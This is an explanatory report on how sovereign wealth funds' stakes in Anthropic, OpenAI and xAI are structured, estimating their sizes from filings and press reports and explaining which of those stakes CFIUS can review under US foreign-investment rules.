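# How sovereign and foreign stakes in frontier AI companies are structured to stay passive

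## Sovereign investors, company shares and the meaning of passive

Several governments hold shares through investment funds in frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general artificial intelligence (AI) models. MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), holds shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) has bought shares in Anthropic and xAI, and Singapore's GIC has bought shares in Anthropic. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) backs Humain, a company that has bought shares in xAI.

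These stakes are usually called "passive", meaning that they should earn their owner a financial return without giving it power over the company or access to its technical secrets. Whether a given stake fits that description depends on company documents and US law, and many of the contracts are private.

### Who directs the funds

A sovereign investor is a state-owned or state-directed fund or company that invests the state's money. The familiar kind puts oil revenue or currency reserves into a wide range of foreign assets. Abu Dhabi conceived MGX more narrowly, as a dedicated vehicle for investing in AI, in 2023 after ChatGPT set off a worldwide rush into the technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). MGX now manages outside investors' money as well as the emirate's.

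MGX's chair is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi and, as Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) notes, the UAE's national security adviser. The role is not obviously ceremonial. He presided over the firm's first board meeting, which "approved several governance and financial matters", according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs inaugural MGX board meeting*. In May 2026 he again chaired a board meeting, which reviewed MGX's part in OpenAI's latest fundraising. Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026) counted that as MGX's fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI, meaning a further purchase by an existing shareholder. These meetings show that MGX's AI stakes come before a board chaired by a security official, but not how much he decides personally.

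Critics focus on that second job. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes Tahnoon as Abu Dhabi's security and intelligence chief and cites press reports and academic research linking him to the hacking and surveillance of Emirati dissidents. He also chairs G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that helped found MGX. G42 declined to comment to The Intercept, and neither company answered its requests to interview him.

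Senior state officials also chair the other funds. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi prime minister, chairs PIF. QIA's chair in 2025 was Sheikh Bandar bin Mohammed bin Saoud Al Thani, who was also governor of Qatar's central bank. GIC is owned by Singapore's government and invests its reserves. Its chair in 2025 was Lee Hsien Loong, who was prime minister until 2024.

### How a funding round works

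A company whose shares do not yet trade on an exchange raises money in funding rounds, in which it sells newly created shares to a group of investors at a negotiated price. Rounds are usually named by letter (Series A, Series B and so on). One or more lead investors settle the price and the main terms, and the others mostly sign the same documents.

Anthropic's Series H round of May 2026 is an unusually large example of this pattern. The law firm Gunderson Dettmer (2026) acted for four lead investors, all private American firms. GIC's copy of the announcement (GIC, 2026) lists GIC as one of six "co-leads", ahead of a longer list of "significant investors". These titles give some indication of who put in money and who negotiated, but they are not legal rights, and a co-lead may have more or fewer rights than an investor further down the list.

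The round raised $65 billion at a "post-money" valuation of $965 billion, which includes the new cash. If all of the money bought new shares, the round's investors acquired 65/965 of the company, or about 6.7 percent. Existing shareholders who bought no more were diluted, meaning that their percentage of the company shrank. A 1 percent stake, for example, would have become about 0.93 percent (900/965 of 1 percent). Dilution gives an investor who wants to keep its percentage a reason to buy more shares each time the company raises money.

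A fund with a fraction of that 6.7 percent will not outvote the other shareholders, so the rights attached to its shares matter more than the size of its stake.

### What the shares bring, and which document grants it

Buying shares can give an investor votes, information, a place on the board or at its meetings, and a claim on profits. The investor may get all of these or only the claim on profits. The rights are spread across several documents, some of which outsiders can read more easily than others.

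The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body for American venture investors, publishes model legal documents. Morgan Lewis' *What's New in the NVCA Model Legal Documents* (2024) reports that both very young and late-stage companies use them, with much variation between deals. The models are therefore good evidence of where negotiations start, but weak evidence of what Anthropic or OpenAI signed with a particular fund.

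The charter, which Delaware law calls the certificate of incorporation, creates the classes of shares and sets the rights of each class. The company files it with the state, so it is public. Built In's *Founders’ Cheatsheet* sorts its terms into economic rights and control rights. Economic rights include dividends and the liquidation preference, which pays investors back ahead of ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or closes down. Control rights include votes and "protective provisions", which require the company to get the consent of a class of investors before it takes certain steps, so a small holder can share in a veto even if it never wins a shareholder vote.

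NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation* gives each share of common stock one vote, but a company's charter can also separate voting power from the claim on profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its stock-market listing, describes Class N shares that have the same claim on profits as the Class A shares on offer but no vote, except where the law requires one. It also describes a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits.

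An investor can get a board seat through the company's charter, which may let one class of shares elect a director, or through a voting agreement in which shareholders promise to back each other's candidates. Directors vote on the company's decisions. A board observer has no vote but attends the meetings and receives the papers, and so hears the company's plans while the directors are still debating them.

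An investor's right to a board observer is often in the investors' rights agreement, a contract between the company and its investors that deals mainly with information and future share sales. NVCA's *Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025) entitles every "Major Investor" (one whose shareholding exceeds a threshold the parties choose) to the company's annual accounts within 180 days of the year's end, quarterly accounts within 45 days of each quarter's end, and the budget once the board has approved it. A Major Investor may also visit the premises, examine the books and question the company's officers. The company can withhold trade secrets, and it can exclude an observer from meetings to protect them.

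The investor must keep what it learns confidential and may use it only to monitor its investment or make decisions about it. However, it may share the information with its affiliates in the ordinary course of business if it tells them to keep it confidential. The model defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the investor, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. For a venture firm that means its sister funds, but for a government-owned fund, a literal reading might include other state companies and perhaps the government itself. Careful lawyers would presumably rule out that reading, since the standard wording does not.

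Most of these contractual rights expire. The model's information, inspection and observer rights lapse immediately before the company's initial public offering (IPO), after which the company publishes its accounts.

A side letter is a separate contract between the company and one investor that can add to the rights in the main documents. A common type, the management rights letter, gives an investor access to managers and typically provides for regular updates and meetings, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. With foreign investors, lawyers often use the side letter to remove rights instead, so that the stake is passive. The drafters' notes to the NVCA agreement describe letters under which the foreign investor gets no board observer, regardless of the terms in the other documents. The agreement also has an optional clause that denies foreign investors "material nonpublic technical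 information", roughly the company's unpublished technical knowledge. According to the notes, this limit should still allow them to receive financial results.

That makes side letters important, but they are also the hardest of these documents to see. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) inventories the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with its S-1. The inventory includes charter documents and an investors' rights agreement, but no side letter with a sovereign fund. There may be no such letters, or Anthropic may not have had to file them.

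### Why the companies want the money, and why governments worry

The companies want investors' money for computing. Training and running large models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and developers have to commit to them years ahead. Semafor put Anthropic's spending on computing at no less than $1.25 billion a month in mid-2026. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's filing, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The two figures probably count different things, since not all computing commitments are leases. Mowshowitz also calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. On those figures, the company needs investors almost entirely for future bills.

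Frontier AI companies get financing from sovereign funds and also from the chip and cloud companies that supply them. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent on its chips, as Rijo explains, and Anthropic cannot draw any of that as cash. Money from a sovereign fund does not carry that restriction. Anthropic at first refused Gulf investment on moral and national-security grounds but later changed its position. In a 2025 memo that Wired obtained and The Intercept quotes, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would gain "a very large benefit" from access to the capital.

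The same memo conceded that the investment would give an authoritarian government "some soft power" over the company. The concern is leverage, since a developer that hopes for more investment may avoid displeasing the investor. Governments also worry about the loss of valuable secrets, namely a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and the methods used to train it. An investor whose chair works in intelligence has an obvious use for both. A separate concern is diversion, in which technology reaches the investor's country legitimately and then moves on to a rival, which in American debates generally means China. This applies more to chips and data centres than to shares, but the same states are often negotiating for all of them at once.

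The main US body that weighs such risks is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency committee under the Secretary of the Treasury. It reviews deals that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. It also reviews certain non-controlling investments in companies involved in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026).

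### Three meanings of "passive"

Sometimes "passive" means that the fund wants a return and does not intend to run the company. CFIUS's rules have long included this idea. The 2011 text, in GPO's *Solely for the purpose of passive investment* (2011), refers to a holder that "does not plan or intend to exercise control". Intentions are hard to check from outside, and they can change after the purchase if the country's ruler or foreign policy changes.

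"Passive" is also a legal category that depends on an investor's conduct and contract terms as well as its plans. This makes the test useful, because a lawyer can check a contract against it. The current rule, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, requires that the holder take no action inconsistent with passive investment. In the rule's example, a foreign company buys a voting interest in an American company and negotiates the right to appoint a director. Negotiating that right is enough to mean the purchase is not solely for passive investment. According to the NVCA notes, an observer's seat is often inconsistent with passive status too.

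The public generally cares about a third sense of "passive", the actual absence of influence. A stake is passive in this sense if the state behind it cannot change what the developer does, whether by instruction, by threat, or because managers guess what the state wants and act on it.

An investor's legal status as passive doesn't always match its actual influence. A foreign director who never speaks fails the legal test but influences nobody. A fund that has no vote or board observer and receives only quarterly accounts may pass the test and still have influence, because the company's executives are thinking about its next investment. Even a right that looks purely financial can give an investor some influence. The standard investors' rights agreement gives large holders the first right to buy new shares, which protects them from dilution. According to the NVCA notes, companies in practice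 often allocate the shares by negotiation and investors waive the strict right, but having it gives them a bargaining position in later rounds.

This does not show that the influence is large. The Intercept, a critic of these deals, wrote that MGX had bought into Anthropic so late that its stake was probably small and its influence limited. But that is a guess based on the size and timing of the purchase. The legal category does not settle the matter either, because it covers rights and conduct and largely leaves out how badly a company wants the money. It remains unclear whether a state can still influence a developer when its stake passes the legal test.

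## The stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

QIA, GIC and MGX invested in Anthropic between September 2025 and November 2026, while its valuation rose from $183 billion to about $1.1 trillion. An Abu Dhabi company had already bought Anthropic shares from an existing shareholder in 2024. MGX has also invested repeatedly in OpenAI, and it invested in xAI alongside QIA and the Saudi company Humain.

The table lists these purchases by company. Figures marked "filed" come from court documents, and the others come from announcements and press reports. A dash means that none of the sources discussed below gives the figure.

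| Company | Date | Foreign buyers | Deal | Company valuation | What the buyers paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2024 | ATIC Third (Abu Dhabi) | Sale by FTX's bankruptcy estate, $884 million (filed) | $18.4 billion (basis of the asking price) | $500 million (filed) |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | QIA, GIC | Series F, $13 billion | $183 billion | – |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | GIC, MGX, QIA | Series G, $30 billion | $380 billion | – |
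| Anthropic | May 2026 | GIC, MGX, QIA, Temasek | Series H, $65 billion | $965 billion | GIC: over $4.5 billion across Series F, G and H |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | MGX | IPO, $93.5 billion | About $1.1 trillion | – |
| OpenAI | 2025 | MGX | Funding round | $300 billion | – |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | MGX | Funding round, $122 billion | $852 billion | – |
| xAI | By June 2026 | MGX | Funding round, $20 billion | – | – |
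| xAI | By June 2026 | QIA, Humain | – | – | – |

The last column is mostly empty because funding announcements tend to give the size of the round and a list of investors, but not how much each investor paid.

### The sale of FTX's shares

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, paid $500 million for Anthropic shares in 2021 and later went bankrupt. In February 2024 a US judge allowed its estate to sell them. The estate then held 7.84 percent of Anthropic, according to court documents cited in Reuters' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds*. The shares were non-voting Class B stock, and the estate based its asking price on Anthropic's latest valuation of $18.4 billion, according to crypto.news' *Sovereign funds circle FTX’s $1b stake in Anthropic*.

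Anthropic would not accept Saudi money, and its executives cited national security, according to an unnamed source in a CNBC report relayed in Newsio's *Anthropic privately rules out Saudi Arabia as potential investor* (2024). Anthropic was not the seller, but The Decoder notes that its founders could reject buyers, although they took no part in the fundraising. Reuters and The Decoder both drew on the CNBC report, so the evidence for the Saudi exclusion comes from a small number of anonymous people. The reports refer to Saudi Arabia in general, and it is unclear whether PIF or any other Saudi fund had made an offer.

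The sale is better documented because a bankruptcy estate has to put its deals before a court. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* gives the terms from the court papers. The estate sold 29.5 million shares to 24 buyers. The largest buyer, an Abu Dhabi company called ATIC Third International Investment, agreed to pay $500 million for 16.6 million shares. The American trading firm Jane Street took 3.3 million for $100 million. Both prices are about $30 a share, so ATIC Third seems not to have paid the premium a buyer might pay for shares with special rights.

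The same figures imply that ATIC Third bought about 2.9 percent of Anthropic. Two-thirds of 7.84 percent is about 5.2 percent, and ATIC Third took a little over half of that. The executives either did not have the same worry about Abu Dhabi as they had about Saudi Arabia or chose not to block the purchase.

None of the $500 million went to Anthropic, because the FTX estate was raising money to repay customers. That may be why, eighteen months later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) could still describe Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital that Anthropic had previously ignored. An Abu Dhabi company already had a stake by then, but Anthropic had not yet raised money from a Gulf fund.

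### GIC, QIA and MGX in Anthropic's own rounds

That changed with the Series F round of September 2025, when Anthropic named QIA a "significant" investor. QIA invested again in Series G in February 2026 and Series H in May, according to Darasha, a reporter for the financial news service Zawya.

GIC also started with Series F. *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) retells an account of the investment from the technology site TechCrunch. GIC had studied Anthropic throughout 2024 without buying. In early 2025 its head of technology investments, Chris Emanuel, met Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, at a San Francisco restaurant, where Rao showed him that better models were bringing in more business customers. CFIUS's rules allow a passive investor to receive this kind of commercial information. GIC also received it before owning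 any shares, so no shareholder agreement could have limited what it learned.

By February 2026 GIC was leading Anthropic's $30 billion Series G round with the American investment firm Coatue. Combs reports in *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding* that MGX was among the co-leads. MGX had probably bought shares before. Varghese (2026) writes in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that the firm already held a stake when it co-led the round, but does not say when or from whom it bought that stake.

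All three funds bought again in Series H. GIC's copy of the announcement lists MGX and Temasek, Singapore's other large state investor, among the "significant investors". It does not list QIA, but Darasha reports that QIA took part.

A fund's absence from a list of key backers is poor evidence that it owns no shares. KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters list from October 2026, includes GIC but omits MGX and QIA, although by then MGX had bought in at least two rounds and QIA in three.

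Buying again also limited the funds' dilution. A fund that bought 1 percent of Anthropic in Series F and nothing afterwards would have owned about 0.86 percent after Series G and H, even if Anthropic had issued no other shares.

Some foreign holders are not state-backed. Faisal reports that Baillie Gifford, a British investment manager, put $1.5 billion into Anthropic over three rounds, about a third of what GIC invested. Baillie Gifford followed the same buying pattern as a sovereign fund: it waited, entered at Series F and returned each time. This pattern is consistent with seeking a financial return, but it does not rule out that a state also wanted something else.

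### The listing and the size of the stakes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The company offered 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, including 147 million that the underwriting banks had an option to buy (Anthropic, 2026). It also sold $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names only technology companies among the private buyers. One of them, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, is foreign, and none is a sovereign fund.

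MGX bought more shares in the IPO, according to a Bloomberg report that Varghese cites. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that its Anthropic stake had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17, meaning its unsold shares were worth that much more than it had paid for them. In the published accounts, the spokesperson doesn't say what the stake was worth or what MGX paid for it, but the gain implies that it was worth at least about $20 billion at that price.

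Shares with a $20 billion gain must be worth more than $20 billion, which at $97.17 means at least 206 million shares. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6 percent of Anthropic, as Lichtenberg reports from the final prospectus, so the company has about 13.3 billion shares in total. MGX therefore held at least 1.5 percent. (At $83 a share the same total gives a company value of $1.1 trillion. Some press reports give $1.5 trillion, which probably counts shares that employees and lenders could still acquire.)

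The share price had fallen to $85 by the following afternoon, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). On 206 million shares or more, that fall would also have reduced the gain by at least $2.5 billion.

GIC's figures allow a better guess at MGX's total stake. GIC invested more than $4.5 billion and owned about 1 percent of Anthropic after the IPO, according to a person familiar with its finances whom Faisal cites. One percent was worth about $13 billion at the first day's close, or 2.9 times what GIC paid. (Faisal's headline figure of fifteen times cannot be right for GIC, but it fits Notable Capital, an American venture firm that bought at a valuation of $61.5 billion.) If MGX's return matched GIC's, MGX paid around $11 billion for shares worth $31 billion, or 2.4 percent of the company.

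This is only an estimate. MGX may have paid less for its earliest shares than GIC did, but it also bought some at $83, which would raise its average price. 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026), a Chinese business report, places MGX among Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding founders and strategic shareholders. A stake of 2 or 3 percent would fit that. Each of the seven founders has about 1.8 percent.

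### The 5 percent line

A US prospectus must name every holder of more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares, so a fund below that threshold can own billions of dollars of stock without appearing in the ownership table. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that no venture capital firm owns more than 5 percent of Anthropic, but that statement may not cover sovereign funds.

MGX is very unlikely to own more than 5 percent of the whole company. A 5 percent stake would be about 665 million shares, worth $65 billion at the first day's close. For its gain to be only $20 billion, MGX would have had to pay $45 billion for those shares.

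The legal test is easier to meet than that because it excludes the non-voting shares that Amazon and Google own. That leaves at most 9.6 billion shares, so 5 percent is about 480 million, for which MGX would have had to pay some $27 billion. Its first fund has $49 billion in commitments, as Varghese reports, and had already invested in 14 companies. A stake of this size would have taken more than half of the fund's total, but it is not impossible, because MGX may have other money to invest.

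GIC's 1 percent is well below the threshold on either count. There is no comparable figure for QIA, but 5 percent of the voting shares was worth about $40 billion at the IPO price, and Darasha puts QIA's total assets at more than $580 billion. To reach 5 percent, QIA would need to hold close to 7 percent of its assets in Anthropic.

Abu Dhabi may hold more of Anthropic than MGX's stake alone, because ATIC Third bought 2.9 percent in 2024. If ATIC Third kept all of its shares, later funding rounds and the IPO would have diluted its stake to roughly 2 percent at most. Adding an MGX stake of 2.4 percent would bring the total to about 4.4 percent of Anthropic, and to around 6 percent of the voting shares if ATIC Third's stock now has votes.

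That calculation is uncertain. ATIC Third may have sold its shares, and they had no votes when it bought them. A prospectus would also combine the two holdings only if one owner controlled both or the two holders had agreed to act together. Still, two stakes from the same emirate can each stay below the threshold while their total is above it.

### OpenAI

Going by reported purchases, MGX has invested in OpenAI more often than in Anthropic. Combs describes a major investment in the 2025 round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion, and participation in large secondary transactions. In a secondary transaction, as in the FTX sale, the investor buys shares from existing shareholders, so its stake grows but the company receives no money.

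In March 2026 OpenAI closed a $122 billion round at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026), a news site. Varghese reports that MGX co-led the round. If the valuation included the new money and all of that money bought new shares, the round's investors received about 14 percent of OpenAI, roughly twice the proportion that Anthropic sold in Series H. MGX has bought OpenAI shares at least six times, through its original purchase and five follow-on investments.

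None of this gives the size of MGX's stake in OpenAI. At a valuation of $852 billion, 5 percent of the company would be worth about $43 billion. MGX has not announced a gain on its OpenAI shares that could be used to estimate the stake, as it did for Anthropic, and the shares have no daily market price. In October 2026 MGX's directors noted that OpenAI was preparing for a possible listing. A prospectus would show whether MGX holds more than 5 percent, but might not give the size of a smaller stake.

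Until then, MGX's position at OpenAI is harder to assess than its position at Anthropic, and it may matter more. A co-lead of a private company's largest round has had a chance to negotiate contracts that stay in force while the company is private, whereas a fund that buys in an IPO gets the same shares as every other buyer.

### xAI, SpaceX and the Saudi holder

MGX joined a $20 billion funding round at xAI, according to Varghese. Semafor lists QIA and Humain as other backers but does not give the size of their investments.

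PIF holds its stake in xAI indirectly, through the Saudi company Humain, which is the shareholder. This matters because the company that signs the investment contract receives the shareholder rights and takes on the confidentiality duties. Humain is also an AI company, so it has more obvious commercial uses for technical knowledge than a fund that holds shares in hundreds of businesses. Semafor names no Saudi holder in Anthropic or OpenAI.

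SpaceX, now xAI's parent company, went public in the summer of 2026 and raised $75 billion, a record for an IPO until Anthropic's. Shareholders of an acquired company usually receive cash or shares in the buyer. MGX seems to have ended up with shares, since its directors discussed an investment in SpaceX at their October meeting, though it could also have bought some of them separately.

Investors who exchanged xAI shares for SpaceX shares now own a smaller percentage of a much larger company with a different business. MGX's directors noted that SpaceX's revenue from leasing out computing capacity was growing faster. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten, which leaves Musk in control of every matter that needs shareholder approval.

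MGX seems unlikely to hold 5 percent of SpaceX through xAI shares alone. If SpaceX sold as much as a fifth of itself to raise $75 billion, the company was worth $375 billion and a 5 percent stake about $19 billion. That is nearly the size of the entire xAI round that MGX joined as one of several investors. SpaceX probably sold a smaller fraction, in which case a 5 percent stake would be worth even more.

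### Disclosed and undisclosed terms

Voting rights are the best-documented term of the stakes in Anthropic. Everyone who bought in its IPO received Class A shares, which have one vote each, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). MGX was one of those buyers, so at least part of its stake has votes, and "passive" cannot mean non-voting here. However, the founders' special share has more voting power on general matters than all other shares combined.

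The class of shares the funds bought in the private rounds is less certain. Anthropic describes the holders of its non-voting Class N shares as "primarily strategic business partners", meaning companies such as Amazon and Google. This suggests that purely financial investors, including sovereign funds, now hold ordinary voting shares. But "primarily" allows for exceptions, and a foreign fund that wanted to reassure CFIUS might well hold Class N shares.

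The contracts Anthropic has filed contain far more detail about its American corporate backers than about the sovereign funds. Amazon has notes that it could convert into shares, but only while its stake is at or below 12 percent. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon could have waived this cap for the IPO but chose not to. Full conversion would have given it 23.6 percent of the company. Rijo found that $30 billion of funding from Google can depend on Anthropic's revenue targets.

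Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets, chip prices and several of the prices at which notes convert into shares in these contracts. Securities rules let a company omit details that it treats as confidential and that are not material, meaning not important enough to affect an investor's decision. The exhibits may include no side letter with a sovereign fund for a similar reason, since a contract with a 1 or 2 percent shareholder may not be material to Anthropic.

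The funds themselves have mostly spoken about returns and the purposes of their investments. When MGX joined Series H, it said in a statement quoted by The National that it was excited to support safety research, more computing capacity and the growth of Anthropic's products. In November its spokesperson added that buying across several rounds had kept its average entry valuation attractive. Neither statement mentions votes, board access or information rights, the terms that would establish whether the stake is legally passive.

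Anthropic's listing has probably made some of the missing terms less important. If its investors' rights agreement follows the NVCA model, any information and observer rights that GIC, QIA and MGX had under it ended just before the IPO. MGX's contracts with OpenAI have had no such cut-off, so MGX presumably still has any information rights it negotiated there in six or more purchases.

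## How CFIUS separates passive investments from reviewable ones

The undisclosed terms of these stakes matter because CFIUS can review only some foreign investments, depending mostly on the rights the investor gets. The rules are in Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, Part 800. Treasury rewrote them after Congress widened CFIUS's powers in 2018, and published the new text with its reasons in *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020). Before the 2018 law, CFIUS could review a foreign purchase only if the buyer might gain control of an American business.

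CFIUS can now review a foreign investment if the investor could control the company, or if an investor without control gets certain rights in a sensitive kind of business. After reviewing a deal, CFIUS can clear it, attach conditions or send it to the President, who can block or unwind it. CFIUS has no power over other investments, however much the investor paid.

CFIUS considers an investor's intentions and capabilities in its risk analysis, which begins only if the deal falls within its jurisdiction. A fund chaired by a national security adviser therefore faces the same jurisdictional tests as a foreign teachers' pension fund.

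CFIUS also decides for itself, at least initially, whether a deal meets the tests. *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2025), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that courts give CFIUS significant deference and advises clients to assume in close cases that it has jurisdiction.

### Control without a majority

Section 800.208 defines control as the power "to determine, direct, or decide important matters" of a company, whether or not the holder uses it. Control requires no minimum percentage stake and can come from a majority or dominant minority of the votes, board seats, a special share, a contract, an informal arrangement with other holders or "other means".

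The section lists ten kinds of important matters, including selling the main assets, approving the budget, issuing shares or debt, choosing new lines of business, signing or ending significant contracts, and appointing or dismissing senior managers. The list also includes the company's policies on non-public technical information and the hiring and firing of staff with access to sensitive technology, both of which are especially relevant to an AI developer.

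In Treasury's examples, control depends little on the percentage held. A foreign fund that buys 7 percent of a company and gets the right to terminate the company's significant contracts has control. A 9 percent holder with a veto over the dismissal of senior executives also has control. But a 13 percent holder that appoints one of seven directors does not, and neither does a 20 percent holder that has signed an irrevocable agreement to stay passive.

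It matters whether a waiver of voting rights is irrevocable. If a foreign company buys half the votes in an American business and promises not to use them for ten years, CFIUS can still review the purchase as a control transaction, because the company will be able to vote once the promise expires. The same is true of a sovereign fund that suspends its rights only temporarily.

Minority investors can have six protections without these counting, in themselves, as control:

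- blocking a sale of all or substantially all of the company's assets, or a voluntary bankruptcy
- blocking contracts between the company and its majority investors
- blocking company guarantees of those investors' debts
- buying more shares to avoid dilution
- blocking changes to the rights of their own class of shares
- blocking charter amendments that affect any of these matters

CFIUS judges any investor protection outside the list case by case. A charter's protective provisions can go beyond the list, for example by requiring investors' consent to new debt. A fund that could block the debt on its own would be much closer to control than one that needed other investors to agree.

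CFIUS can also consider several holders together. Five foreign investors who each own 10 percent of a company have control if they have arranged to vote as a block, but not otherwise. CFIUS takes into account whether the holders belong to, or take orders from, the same foreign state, so it could consider MGX and ATIC Third together if both still hold Anthropic shares. Without special rights, a combined stake of 4 or 5 percent would still be unlikely to give them control, because the founders' share can outvote all the others on general matters.

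Some companies complained that this definition is too broad and discourages investment. The Treasury Department declined to narrow it, saying that Congress had not told it to do so.

### The exclusion for stakes of 10 percent or less

Under section 800.302(b), a purchase is not a control transaction if it leaves the foreign investor with 10 percent or less of the votes and is "solely for the purpose of passive investment". The limit applies to votes, "regardless of the dollar value" of the stake. A 3 percent stake in Anthropic would be well under the limit, even though it was worth about $33 billion at the IPO price.

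Section 800.243 sets out what "solely" requires. The investor must not plan or intend to exercise control, and it must have no rights that would give it control if used. It must also have none of the rights that would make the deal a covered investment (explained below). Finally, it must not have or develop any purpose other than passive investment, or do anything inconsistent with that purpose. Because this condition covers purposes developed later, an investor can lose the exclusion after the purchase by changing its plans or behaviour.

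A state fund could find it harder than a private one to show that it is investing solely as a passive investor. A government that wants to build an AI industry may buy shares for the return and also hope that the developer will open a data centre in its country. If CFIUS concluded that this hope was part of the reason for the purchase, the exclusion for passive investments would not apply.

Even if a fund loses the exclusion, CFIUS can review the deal only if the fund could decide important matters. A 3 percent holder with no special rights almost certainly could not, so a hidden motive alone is not enough for CFIUS to review a small stake.

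The 10 percent exclusion applies only to the control test, so the size of a stake doesn't settle whether CFIUS can review it. A 1 percent stake is still reviewable if it carries any covered-investment right. A 12 percent stake is not reviewable if it carries neither control nor any of those rights, but the investor has to show from the facts that it lacks control because it can't rely on the exclusion. Latham & Watkins list small passive stakes among the deals generally beyond CFIUS's reach, which is right in practice because an investor with any covered-investment right is by definition not passive.

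### Covered investments

Under section 800.211, a covered investment is a foreign investment that does not give the investor control of a "TID US business", which is one that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investment must also give the investor access to material nonpublic technical information, a board seat or observer role, or involvement in certain decisions. There is no minimum size, though most of Treasury's examples use stakes of 4 or 5 percent.

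Section 800.232 defines **technical information** narrowly. The information must be unpublished, and it must either explain the design, location or operation of listed critical infrastructure or be necessary to design, develop, test or make a critical technology. Financial information about a company's performance does not count. In one example, a foreign fund buys 5 percent of a technology developer, which agrees to tell the fund when a prototype is finished. That notice is not technical information as long as it leaves out the technical details. Access to the source code of a pipeline's control system does count.

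CFIUS can review an investment once the investor gets the right to see such information, even if the investor never uses that right. Treasury gave this answer when companies asked whether "theoretical or potential access" counted.

An investor meets the test if it has a director or observer on the board, or the right to nominate someone to it. Treasury does not require any link to technology, so the standard clause allowing a company to exclude an observer from sensitive discussions does not stop the deal from being a covered investment. A seat on a parent company's board also counts if the sensitive work happens in a subsidiary.

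A foreign investment can be reviewable if it involves the investor, other than by voting its shares, in "substantive decisionmaking" about critical technology, sensitive personal data or listed critical infrastructure. Section 800.245 of the CFIUS regulations defines this as decisions on significant matters, such as research budgets, corporate strategy, security protocols, specific contracts and strategic partnerships, and excludes administrative decisions.

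Section 800.229 sets a low threshold for involvement, covering any "right or ability to participate", including giving input into a final decision or advice to the person making it. In one of Treasury's examples, an investor with a 4 percent stake has made a covered investment because the company must consult the investor before licensing a critical technology, even though the company can ignore the investor's advice.

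An investor can vote its shares, read the accounts and buy more shares in later rounds without falling into any of these three categories. It can also license technology under an ordinary commercial contract, which Treasury leaves to the export-control rules because licensing does not involve buying part of a business.

Some investors are exempt from the covered-investment test because of where they come from. Latham & Watkins listed the excepted foreign states in 2025 as Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Treasury chose all but New Zealand, which was added later, for their close intelligence and defence-industry ties with the United States. Singapore and the Gulf states are not on the list, so GIC faces the same test as MGX. Baillie Gifford, the British investor in Anthropic, might be able to take an observer seat without review. It would have to show, among other things,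 that at least three-quarters of its directors and all of its large shareholders came from excepted states or the United States. The exemption does not apply to the control test.

### Why a frontier developer is probably a TID US business

A frontier developer most plausibly qualifies through personal data. To count as sensitive under section 800.241, data must either identify people and fall into one of ten categories, or consist of genetic test results. The categories include physical and mental health, signs of financial distress, location, and biometric identifiers such as voiceprints. Data in the ten categories counts only if the company has held such data on more than a million people at some point in the previous year, plans to do so as part of its main business, or tailors its products to US national-security agencies or their staff.

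People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and states of mind. If CFIUS treated those conversations as health or financial data, a service with tens of millions of American users would easily exceed the rule's threshold of one million people. The rule's text supports that reading, though it was written with insurers, clinics and mapping apps in mind. The category for private messages fits less well because it covers communication between users, not between a user and a machine.

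A developer that makes a special version of its model for an intelligence agency may fall into the category even with fewer than a million users. Storing the data with a cloud company wouldn't exempt it, because a business that holds data indirectly also qualifies.

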